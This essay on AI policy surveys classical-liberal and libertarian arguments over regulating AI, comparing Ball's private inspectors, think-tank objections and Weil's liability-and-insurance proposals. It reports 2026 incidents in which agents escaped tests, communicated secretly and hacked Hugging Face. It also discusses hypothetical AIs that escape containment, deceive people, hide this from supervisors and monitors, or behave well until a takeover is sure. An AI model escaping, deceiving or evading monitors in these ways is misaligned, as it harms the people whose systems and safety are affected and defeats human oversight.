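Events in 2026 make it harder to rely on limiting what AI agents can reach. The Harvard Gazette reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. In an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, agents violated their instructions, communicated secretly through message boards and hacked into outside databases. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing defenders of technology, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. The breaches were very far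 from extinction, but they show that agents can get past boundaries their developers set.

They are also hard to classify in Ball's terms. He defines catastrophic risk as human misuse and existential risk as the idea that an AI will want to kill or enslave humanity. Neither definition would cover an agent that disabled a hospital's computers while pursuing an ordinary task, with no human attacker and no wish to hurt anyone.

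Ball would let the courts deal with at least some such cases. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* describes a hypothetical in which a model escapes during internal testing at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and starts scamming people online. The company would be liable, because the proposed liability protection covers only misuse by customers. Liability may be enough for scams. But if the escaped model did $5 trillion of damage, xAI could not pay for it, and Ball's economic argument would again support prevention. His 2025 proposal already lists alignment and control methods among the safeguards that governance should encourage. Someone who accepts his reasoning but thinks loss of control is more likely than he does could ask the same private bodies to inspect for it more strictly.

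### Justifying a law by predicting a worse one

Ball predicts that the state will step in anyway, but that prediction doesn't by itself justify the intervention. A shopkeeper who expects a gang to demand protection money may be wise to negotiate a low rate, but the gang still has no right to the money. A libertarian who argues from rights could likewise help draft a narrow AI law while denying that the state has the right to impose it on developers who have wronged nobody.

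Ball's prediction matters more to a liberal who judges policies by their results, because if it is right, the likely alternative to limited regulation is a government monopoly on the best AI, not a free market. Nonzero's *This Week’s Taco* explains why such a monopoly could be worse than ordinary overregulation. Bad regulation of most industries can stifle initiative, but officials with strong control over AI might start a world war or secretly manipulate the public.

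Even so, a limited law is worth supporting on this ground only if it makes a takeover less likely, and it might make one more likely. One reader of Ball's essay worried that government review of models before release could become full control under a later administration. Ball himself says regulation accumulates like brush in a forest. The private bodies he proposes would need the government's authorisation, so officials who wanted more power could threaten to withdraw it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to restrain AI companies while leaving few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. To achieve what Ball wants, a law would have to restrain officials as well as developers.

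Cowen's distrust of government has since led him to a more cautious position. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports that in October he favoured light regulation for now, because overregulation would have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He offered no data for this. His position is compatible with his earlier call for limited interference, but if rules do tend to multiply, interference meant to be perpetual will be hard to keep limited. Cowen also signed an economists' statement in favour of guardrails, but the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* describes the statement as concerning AI's effects on jobs and prosperity.

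Politicians could also face pressure to act on problems that Ball wants the state to leave alone. A reader told him that if AI destroyed many jobs, the left would probably overreact, much as the right might overreact to security threats, and that it would be sensible to plan for this now. But Ball opposes regulation to protect jobs because he sees no problem yet for it to solve. By his own standard, then, expecting politicians to act is not enough to justify a rule. His case for regulating misuse has to rest on the danger itself, the duty of defence and the weak incentives of developers, while the expectation of political action is mainly a reason for liberals to write the rule early.

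## Free-market organisations that reject new AI regulation

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University and the R Street Institute are American free-market organisations that have published arguments against most new AI regulation. Some of their writers doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others think regulation would fail or do harm of its own, however great the danger.

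People who oppose regulation because they doubt the danger might support it if the evidence of danger became stronger, but those who would oppose it even if the danger were certain disagree with Ball about what the state may do. Many articles against regulation make both arguments, so the exceptions an author allows are often the clearest sign of their position.

### Broughel's comparison with Kyoto

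In *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), the economist James Broughel compares the debate over existential risk from AI with the 1990s debate over climate change. In 1997 CEI published a book about whether the United States should join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. CEI's founder, Fred Smith, ended the book with a set of questions for judging dangers like climate change. Broughel applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks.

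Broughel begins with the scientific questions of whether AGI is possible, when it might arrive and what dangers it would bring. Then he asks how large the harm would be. If AGI is harmless, the state may have little to do except repeal old rules, and if it does moderate harm, existing regulation may be enough. Before treating the danger as existential, he wants a demonstration that widespread, irreversible harm could occur and is relatively likely under certain conditions. Last, he asks whether any policy could prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

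A government that takes the danger seriously can then try to prevent the harm through rules, or build resilience by leaving markets to make society richer and so better able to cope with whatever goes wrong. Broughel compares prevention and resilience in eight situations, which differ in how dangerous AGI is and what policy can achieve. Resilience does better in four, and prevention is never clearly better, so he makes resilience the default.

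That count is less informative than it looks because it leaves out how likely each situation is and how much we would lose by guessing wrong. Resilience wins easily if AGI is harmless, for example, but nobody deciding today knows whether it will be. Wealth also helps a country recover from a flood or an epidemic, but not from extinction. Broughel acknowledges that society may get only one chance to deal with an existential risk. He replies that prevention can make the danger worse, because a pause might stop careful developers while North Korea or a terrorist group carried on.

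The Kyoto comparison also supports both sides. The United States stayed out of the treaty and, as Broughel points out, roughly met its target without many of the measures the treaty's supporters had wanted. This suggests that a frightening forecast need not justify an expensive law. But Broughel also says that scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming, which was less clear when Smith was writing. A danger can therefore be real while the evidence for it is still in dispute. Warming also builds up over decades, so a country that acts late can still limit the damage, whereas no country could act after an AI had killed everyone.

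### Pascal's mugging

Broughel also warns about "Pascal's mugging", a term from a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward tomorrow. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that he is honest still makes handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

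Extinction can distort a cost-benefit calculation in the same way. Suppose a law costs $100 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $12.5 million each. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the law saves another million on average, and the cost falls to about $100,000 each. A legislator who assumes enough future lives can make almost any law look cheap, however little it reduces the danger.

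Broughel would therefore rely less on this kind of calculation. He asks for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. He applies this test to the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He argues that there was little evidence for the letter's assumption that more computing power meant more danger.

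His warning applies to people who want drastic action even though they think the chance of catastrophe is tiny. It doesn't apply to Soares and Yudkowsky, who think building superintelligence would probably cause extinction. They may be wrong, but their argument isn't a Pascal's mugging, which relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

The demand for empirical evidence is also harder to meet for an event that can happen only once. Broughel generally prefers to wait and deal with risks as they emerge. He admits that waiting could be a mistake with existential risks, but he presumes that warning signs would appear before a catastrophe. His position therefore depends on such signs appearing and on people recognising them in time.

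### Existing law and the cost of delay

Even if AI does serious harm, existing law may already cover it. Broughel says agencies can use their present powers against many of the problems AI causes, such as fraud and discrimination. Marc Friedman, who writes from outside the four organisations, develops the point in *Freedom First* (2026). Fraud law applies when someone uses AI to defraud customers, and a person whose reputation is ruined by a faked video can sue for defamation. Friedman wants the state to identify the harm and the person responsible, then impose a proportionate penalty. He opposes requiring developers to get a licence before they release anything.

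Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has taken a similar view, even though OpenAI's agents attacked his company's systems in the summer of 2026. He thinks existing law on cyberattacks is probably enough if officials enforce it and adapt it to AI. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) treats his opinion as unusually credible because his company was the target. He does know what harm the attack did, but he also runs a business built on open models, which strict rules might put at a disadvantage, and the laws he trusts were already in force when the attack happened.

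In all these examples, the victim can still complain and the defendant might be able to pay. Existing law may handle most AI harms and still be inadequate for the $5 trillion attack that worries Ball. Friedman takes some dangers seriously, but the ones he lists are bias, surveillance, fraud and manipulation, not mass death.

Regulation can also cause deaths by delaying useful inventions. Broughel's example is golden rice, which was genetically engineered to provide vitamin A to people whose diets lack it. By some estimates, European rules on modified crops delayed it by as much as ten years, and he blames the delay for countless deaths in poor countries. The rules followed the precautionary principle, that it is better to be safe than sorry, but Broughel objects that bans are also unsafe because people die without the things they prohibit.

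Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, has made this argument for years. He was previously a senior research fellow at Mercatus, which published his book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2016. He uses the title phrase to mean a general freedom to develop new technology without asking a regulator first. The book argues that policy based on fear of the worst outcome prevents the best ones. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hacking, arguing that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the most powerful security tools, the longer they stay vulnerable to attackers.

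Suppose, as a rough calculation, that faster progress in AI would save a million lives a year. A year's delay would then lead to a million deaths, or one for every 8,000 people alive. Even ignoring future generations, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks it would lower the chance by 1 in 100 would readily accept the delay, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would reject it. The deaths caused by delay are therefore a strong argument against regulation only if the danger is very small or the delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. Golden rice was an easier case because nobody seriously expected it to cause human extinction.

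### Rivals who would not stop

Thierer's most distinctive argument is that a worldwide halt to AI development would not work. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for R Street, predicts that most countries would refuse to join one, since no major power will give up a capability its adversaries are developing, and that some signatories would cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built biological weapons on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against landmines.

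He does not claim that arms control always fails. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. But he thinks it is impossible to tell how much of the decline is due to treaties, because nuclear weapons are also extremely expensive and hard to make. Software is neither bulky nor scarce, so inspectors would find it harder to control. Inspectors lost track of 2.5 tons of uranium in Libya in 2023, so he doubts that they could keep track of algorithms.

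To enforce a halt, governments would have to monitor scientists' work everywhere, in real time. Nick Bostrom has suggested such surveillance as one way to prevent a catastrophe, while admitting that it carries enormous risks. Thierer thinks it might not work and could give governments repressive control over communication and movement. He quotes another writer's remark that "[g]lobal totalitarianism is its own existential risk". A halt would also hold back useful research, because the same science can produce a robot that kills soldiers and one that helps paralysed people walk.

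Soares and Yudkowsky's treaty relies largely on controlling specialised chips. Thierer's doubts about controlling software apply less to that part of the plan than to the proposed ban on research.

Thierer's examples of governments cheating on weapons agreements are harder to apply to superintelligence. A government that secretly makes anthrax gets a weapon, but one that believed Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it in secret. If it thought he was exaggerating, however, it would see a chance to overtake its rivals, and Thierer's examples suggest it would cheat.

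This argument against worldwide bans carries less weight against domestic safety rules. A law requiring American developers to secure their test systems would not obviously help China overtake them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) does extend the concern about rivals to some lesser measures, arguing that American fear of open-source AI is ceding ground to China. That reasoning depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies, and cheap precautions might hardly slow them at all.

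### What they said after the incidents of summer 2026

The R Street Institute continued to oppose new regulators after AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Its *Containment Failure* (2026), by Mark Dalton, describes the incidents as ordinary security failures. Many commentators had called the agents "rogue" and blamed misalignment, and so demanded more regulation or a slowdown. Dalton replies that engineers have known for decades how to contain untrusted software. He concludes that developers need better-designed systems and more security specialists on their test teams, "rather than more government oversight bodies".

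He has some good evidence for his diagnosis. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. By its own analysis, using the public ChatGPT set-up would have made a breakout more than 100 times less likely. Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Staff also noticed service outages during the test but treated them as minor faults, when standard practice would have been to stop and look for the cause.

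Yet OpenAI's failure to prevent the attack looks worse the easier it was to prevent. The man with the dam also knew how to repair it, but the repairs cost him more than they saved him. Dalton says the market is beginning to supply the engineering solutions. He shows that developers could buy them, but not whether all developers will without a law or the threat of a lawsuit.

In September, Cato's Jennifer Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that society has found better ways to balance the risks of technology than shutting down innovation. Later that month, Cato published *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, in which Rikki Schlott (2026) said her libertarian leanings made her suspicious when everyone suddenly became "very populist and passionate about an issue". That is a sensible reason to slow down before legislating, but one would expect sudden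 public alarm whether the warning was real or false.

In October the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary commitment on the companies' responsibilities. Writing for Cato, Juan Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions unanswered. By November he was prepared to discuss legislation. Members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but the president preferred a light touch and could veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw a chance for "sensible, light-touch regulation" that would address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

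This goes further than welcoming a voluntary promise, but it is weak evidence that Cato now takes the danger more seriously. The opportunity Londono describes comes from the balance of power in Washington, and a libertarian who thought the danger was exaggerated might still prefer a mild law to a harsh one.

### Doubting the danger or rejecting the remedy

Broughel would drop his objection if the danger were proven. He thinks concrete evidence of existential risk is scarce and puts the burden of proof on people who want regulation, but he says strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to AI software that would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. He describes a licensing scheme he might consider, with a clear path to success, flexibility for small firms and open-source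 developers, and an easy way to repeal it.

Broughel's position is therefore closer to Ball's than their rhetoric suggests. Ball thinks AI will probably help people make biological weapons soon, and Broughel has said what he would accept in that case. They might still argue over whether a particular law would do more good than harm, but they agree that the state may restrain a developer to prevent mass death.

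Thierer's position is more mixed. In *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he calls the danger from powerful AGI "hypothetic" and the danger of authoritarian control over computing and science "very real". Even if he accepted that the AGI danger was real, he would probably oppose a global regulator, because he expects it to fail or become a tyranny. Of these authors, he comes closest to rejecting the remedy regardless of the danger.

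Even so, he objects only to particular remedies. He says some precautionary regulation may be necessary for killer robots, since everyone would agree that their danger is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. In a draft of the study, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he also allows that one or two governments may have to act alone when a threat to national security is "clearer and more immediate". He wants the United States to keep up with its adversaries' AI, which gives the state a considerable role in defence. If inspectors could enforce limits on dangerous AI without mass surveillance, he would lose much of his case against such limits.

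Thierer also has an objection that doesn't depend on doubting the danger. In June 2026, after the takedown of an Anthropic model, he and Neil Chilson criticised an "escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). They said people should object even if they disagreed with Anthropic's approach to regulation. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer warned about what could happen to companies that are out of political favour. Officials may still be biased when a technology is dangerous. This is a reason to bind them with clear rules, but it would not justify leaving a proven danger alone.

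Huddleston denies in her title that the world is about to end, and she opposes shutting down innovation. That leaves open what she would accept if she thought a catastrophe likely. Dalton accepts that the breaches happened but denies that they reveal a deeper problem of control, so he too disagrees with advocates of regulation largely about the facts. Friedman comes closer to an objection of principle, since he opposes any system in which developers need government approval, but he describes the burden of proof as "a high bar", which implies that someone could meet it.

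None of these authors argues that the state must allow a company to expose millions of people to a serious risk of death. They also don't rely much on Nozick's claim that officials may not restrain someone who is violating nobody's rights. They argue mainly from consequences, so they could change their minds if the estimates of those consequences changed.

### Ball's charge of denial

Ball gives a harsher explanation of libertarian doubts in Hyperdimensional. He says that libertarians who fear a government takeover of AI have "mostly defaulted to denying that the catastrophic risks exist", and that they have played the risks down in increasingly elaborate ways as the evidence has grown clearer. If he is right, they are reasoning backwards, because the prospect of a tyrannical regulator is a good reason to oppose the regulator but is not evidence about whether an AI system can help a terrorist.

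Thierer and Broughel had in effect answered Ball's charge before he made it. Thierer openly fears the remedy and weighs that fear against the danger, as anyone judging by consequences should. Broughel names the kind of evidence that would change his mind, which someone determined to deny the danger would avoid doing. The charge is stronger against writers who treat doubts about extinction as a reason to reject every proposal. Ball also doubts that AI will end the world. He makes an exception for human misuse, and an argument that AI will not kill everyone doesn't show that it can't help someone attack a power grid.

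Londono's November proposal is close to Ball's advice that sceptics of state power should define a narrow role for the state early. Londono wants Congress to pass a limited law while many of its members would prefer a much broader one.

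## Making developers pay through the courts

Ball's private inspectors would have to decide in advance which precautions a developer must take. The law professor Gabriel Weil would rather let people sue developers after an accident, for sums large enough that developers choose to take precautions themselves. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that American law can't yet do this, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for.

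Victims can already sue a developer for negligence, but they have to prove carelessness. Weil would first remove that requirement by applying strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI. Courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that put others at great risk even when people are careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger injures a neighbour, its owner has to pay damages even if the cage was strong.

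Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Developers could not deploy a model unless they found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk themselves. Finally, he would have courts award punitive damages, beyond what the victim lost, when a small accident shows that the developer was risking a much larger one.

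### Leaving the precautions to developers

Liability appeals to classical liberals partly because it doesn't require officials to know how to make AI safe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that even the leading companies don't know how to do that, and that he doesn't think Congress knows better. If a company believes that releasing its model now carries a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that better tools for inspecting the model will exist in six months, Weil wants it to wait. A regulator could require the delay only if they knew about the tools and the danger, whereas a company that expects to pay for the risk has its own reason to wait. Hayek similarly argued that economic planning would fail because officials could not gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

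The rule on abnormally dangerous activities is also general. Judges developed it long before language models existed, so a legislature would not have to define "frontier AI" and revise the definition every year. Developers would pay damages only after someone had been hurt, which partly answers the complaint that Soares would penalise them for harm that is merely predicted.

The insurance requirement is less attractive to a classical liberal. Weil suggests that a regulator set the amount of cover each model needs by estimating the worst harm it could cause. He prefers this to a licensing system in which an official approves or rejects each model, because the insurer and the developer would decide whether the model's benefits justify its risks. But he admits that the result is a hybrid of liability and regulation. A developer that could not buy the required insurance would have to keep its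 model off the market, even though it had harmed nobody.

### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil's punitive damages address harms that no victim could collect for, such as extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and losses that would bankrupt the developer and exceed its insurance. Weil understands that current policies stop at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. His paper assumed that developers could insure against as much as $1 trillion, but he would now start with a low figure and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more coverage.

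Suppose a company deploys a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. No company could pay $10 trillion, so the threat of being sued for the catastrophe does little to discourage the deployment. But the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that would cost its victims $50 million, which the company could pay.

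If a court awards only the $50 million, the company pays nothing for the larger risk it took. To make the company pay for the full $1 billion risk, the court must add $100 billion in punitive damages, because the smaller accident happens in only one of every hundred such deployments. The company then faces a 1 in 100 chance of paying $100 billion, which is an expected cost of $1 billion, so it will spend up to that much to remove the flaw before deploying the model. In general, if p is the chance of the catastrophe, H its size and q the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive damages must be p × H ÷ q.

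The award has to be larger when smaller accidents are rarer. The court would need to award $10 billion at 1 in 10, but $1 trillion at 1 in 1,000, which is more than Anthropic's $800 billion. A company that could pay only $10 billion would treat the $100 billion award as a $10 billion one, and so would bear only a tenth of the risk. Because developers can be judgment-proof against punitive damages too, punitive damages work best when smaller accidents are fairly common and the developer is rich or well insured.

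In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers honestly. It tricks and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million.

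That figure is too low unless the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the trial had only a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong in this way, the company would have expected to pay only $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk, so the jury would have to award $20 billion. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes spreading the cost of the uncollectable risk across the cases that reach court, which would require this adjustment.

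American law would not currently allow most such awards. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a developer whose model causes harm has usually shown neither. Judges also limit the ratio of punitive damages to the victim's loss under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Punitive damages would be 200 times the loss in the clinical trial and 2,000 times the loss in the $100 billion case. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples and thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. Even so, his proposal needs a considerable change in the law, so a classical liberal can't defend it simply as leaving the matter to the courts.

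### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a similar scheme in an earlier blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to an AI system that improves itself very quickly until nobody can control it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger was real and do little harm if it wasn't. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also work to prevent the disaster.

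Hanson, like Weil, combines strict liability with required insurance, but he sets the damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M and F in advance. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, from a list of eight that includes self-improvement, intentional deception, theft, and fighting the owner for control. If the victims lose $50 million, M is $50 million and F is 10, an accident with three of the signs costs the owner $100 billion. With two signs it costs $10 billion, so a dispute over whether the AI intended to deceive anyone could change the damages by $90 billion.

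Yudkowsky, who otherwise wants a ban, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A LessWrong writer who reused Hanson's title for his own post at first thought the scheme was almost a total ban, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause or ban. He proposed that the most ambitious laboratories carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, a traditional classical-liberal aim. Weil replies that the formula is fairly arbitrary and that several of the warning signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty of discretion. He thinks it is better to estimate the risk itself, even if the estimate is poor. But he would welcome a simpler formula if someone found a good one, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

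Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a wider group than the victims. This makes sense if the developer endangered everybody. But most of the award would then compensate people for a catastrophe that never reached them, which is awkward for libertarians who think courts exist to restore what a wrongdoer took.

### Courts or regulators

The main published debate over Weil's proposal took place in *Lawfare*, an online journal of law and national security. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and should support the regulators afterwards. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Weil replied in August that liability should come first and other policies should fill its gaps.

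Both sides accept several points in favour of courts. Companies can lobby a single agency more easily than many judges in different states. A court can consider each accident on its facts, while a regulator has to keep revising its rules as the technology changes. Courts usually treat following regulations as the minimum a careful company should do, so the threat of a lawsuit can encourage companies to do more.

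In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that it saves effort because courts act only after an accident. He thought regulation had the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when it might escape being sued. Frontier AI developers know far more than officials, but the worst harms exceed their wealth, and victims may not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses her bank password to a thief and never learns that he used an AI system.

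Weil proposes punitive damages and insurance to address the problem that a developer's wealth limits the damages it can pay. He also argues that regulators can't avoid estimating the danger. An agency needs some idea of the size of a risk to decide how costly a precaution to require, and it has to decide before anything has gone wrong. A jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed.

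Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the developers who most underestimate the danger will deploy the most dangerous models. A company that sincerely believes its model is harmless won't fear a lawsuit over it. Here Weil relies on the insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk and so has reason to be more cautious than its customer. This helps only if insurers can judge the risk and are willing to cover it. The *Lawfare* critics note that insurers may find the danger too uncertain and too large to insure. In that case the insurance requirement would become a ban, and insurers would in effect decide which models may exist.

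Strict liability is also disputed because it would charge a developer for all the harm it does without rewarding it for the good it may do for people who never pay it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) uses this argument to defend negligence liability. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, the developer may make it refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

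Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately, and Shavell took the same view in 2018. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the chatbot's developer would still lose money on each risky answer. The government would have to reward particular useful answers, which would require great expertise. Classical liberals have a further reason to dislike subsidies, which would expand public spending to correct a rule meant to keep government small. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could also harm the people it protects by greatly raising the cost of insuring against injury.

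### The nuclear precedent

Congress has already combined liability with compulsory insurance for another dangerous technology, nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant operators to buy insurance but limits how much they can owe after an accident. The public bears the risk of any damage above the limit.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues from this precedent that clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI can direct money towards studying the risks and designing safer systems. He adds that they can make later regulation easier but can't replace it.

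Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model because of its limit on liability. He thinks society wants AI developers to bear precisely the extreme risks that the Act takes away from nuclear operators. The limit makes sense if liability is mainly meant to ensure victims get some money, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He adds that officials know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody could write rules that would make AI systems safe regardless of how capable they were. Weil took his *Lawfare* opponents to be recommending the Act, but they had mentioned it only as an example of a legislature changing liability rules.

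Libertarians have their own reason to object to the limit. It subsidises risk, like the limited liability of shareholders that Soares criticises, and forces the public to insure a company against its own accidents. Ball's plan to protect certified developers from some lawsuits involves a similar trade. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company that can earn such protection by meeting a standard has less reason to exceed it, and safety methods may stop improving. That would be a serious problem in a field where, as Ball himself says, the first standards will probably be wrong.

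### Catastrophes without warning

Courts could not award damages after human extinction, so Weil's scheme depends entirely on smaller accidents happening first. He concedes that it works badly if such accidents are unlikely. A capable AI system that meant to seize control might behave perfectly until it was sure of success. If developers and their insurers expected that, they would see little chance of paying punitive damages and would ignore the threat. Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect such behavior, but he offers little evidence that smaller accidents will come first.

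A reader of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a related worry, that liability might discourage only the small incidents. In the $10 trillion example, the company would pay up to $1 billion for a patch that prevented the smaller accident, even if the patch left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Everyone else would be worse off without the warning that accident would have given. Weil would therefore reduce the punitive damages when preventing the smaller accident does little to prevent the larger one. This gives companies less reason to prevent only the smaller accidents, but it also means they pay less for the risk of catastrophe they create.

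He also admits that developers may be mistaken. A company might deploy a system that looks safe on all the evidence but kills everyone. He says only an outright ban could solve that problem, and he doubts that governments could enforce one worldwide. This will not reassure someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Liability is better suited to misuse, because criminals are likely to attempt many small, clumsy attacks before anyone succeeds with an enormous one.

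The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an early test case for developer liability. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined an AI model writing a computer worm during testing, and the worm escaping because of weak containment. They thought the developer could be liable under existing law. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also broke out of a test. A court could assess the damage to Hugging Face fairly easily, but to apply Weil's rule it would also have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe.

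### Criminals who misuse a model

When a criminal uses a model to hurt people, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. American courts tend to accept this defence if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. AI companies have warned publicly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would find it hard to call those crimes unforeseeable. But courts in different states might disagree, as they have about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

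The traditional liberal rule of punishing the attacker rather than the toolmaker makes sense for most tools. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency account. Almost no one would make the developer pay for the theft, though strict liability for every misuse would require it. Supporters of strict liability could limit it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that finds weaknesses in ordinary code is useful to both attackers and defenders.

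Courts also rarely apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. A legislature would probably have to change this before Weil's rule could cover much misuse. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of a model it had released for anyone to download. But he accepts that liability could not reach some less direct harms. For example, Chinese developers might learn from Meta's model and start to catch up, which might push OpenAI into releasing a dangerous system too early. No court would make Meta pay for a resulting accident, so Weil allows that open models may need some direct regulation.

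### Asking a jury to estimate the danger

Ball concedes that supporters of liability have a point. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he compares them with earlier reformers of tort law and says most of them sincerely believe that lawsuits will make companies compete on safety. But he distrusts juries on technical questions such as whether a developer designed its model with enough care.

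Strict liability avoids that question, but Weil's punitive damages raise a harder one. A jury would have to decide how likely the developer should have thought a catastrophe was before deployment, even though the catastrophe didn't happen. Each side would bring experts, who would disagree at least as much as AI researchers do in public.

Weil replies that juries can make large mistakes as long as they err about equally in both directions, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But this assumes that developers can pay any award. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, which is also the most the company can pay. If half of juries award nothing and the other half award $200 billion, the average award is correct, but the company pays only $50 billion on average. Erratic juries would therefore make a developer too careless even if they were unbiased.

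Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. A developer that tests thoroughly may create documents that later prove it knew of a risk. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He concludes that independent experts or officials must oversee the testing. Strict liability reduces the problem, since ignorance no longer protects a developer from paying for the accident itself. But Weil would set punitive damages by what the developer knew or should have known, so an alarming test result could still cost it billions.

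### The liability bills of 2025 and 2026

Legislators have begun to change the rules, mostly in response to chatbots that allegedly encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five other cases. Settlements may compensate families, but they leave the law unclear because no court decides what the developer owed.

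California passed a law in 2025 that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would give minors similar rights, and Florida's would allow claims of up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for defective products. Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, but the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty.

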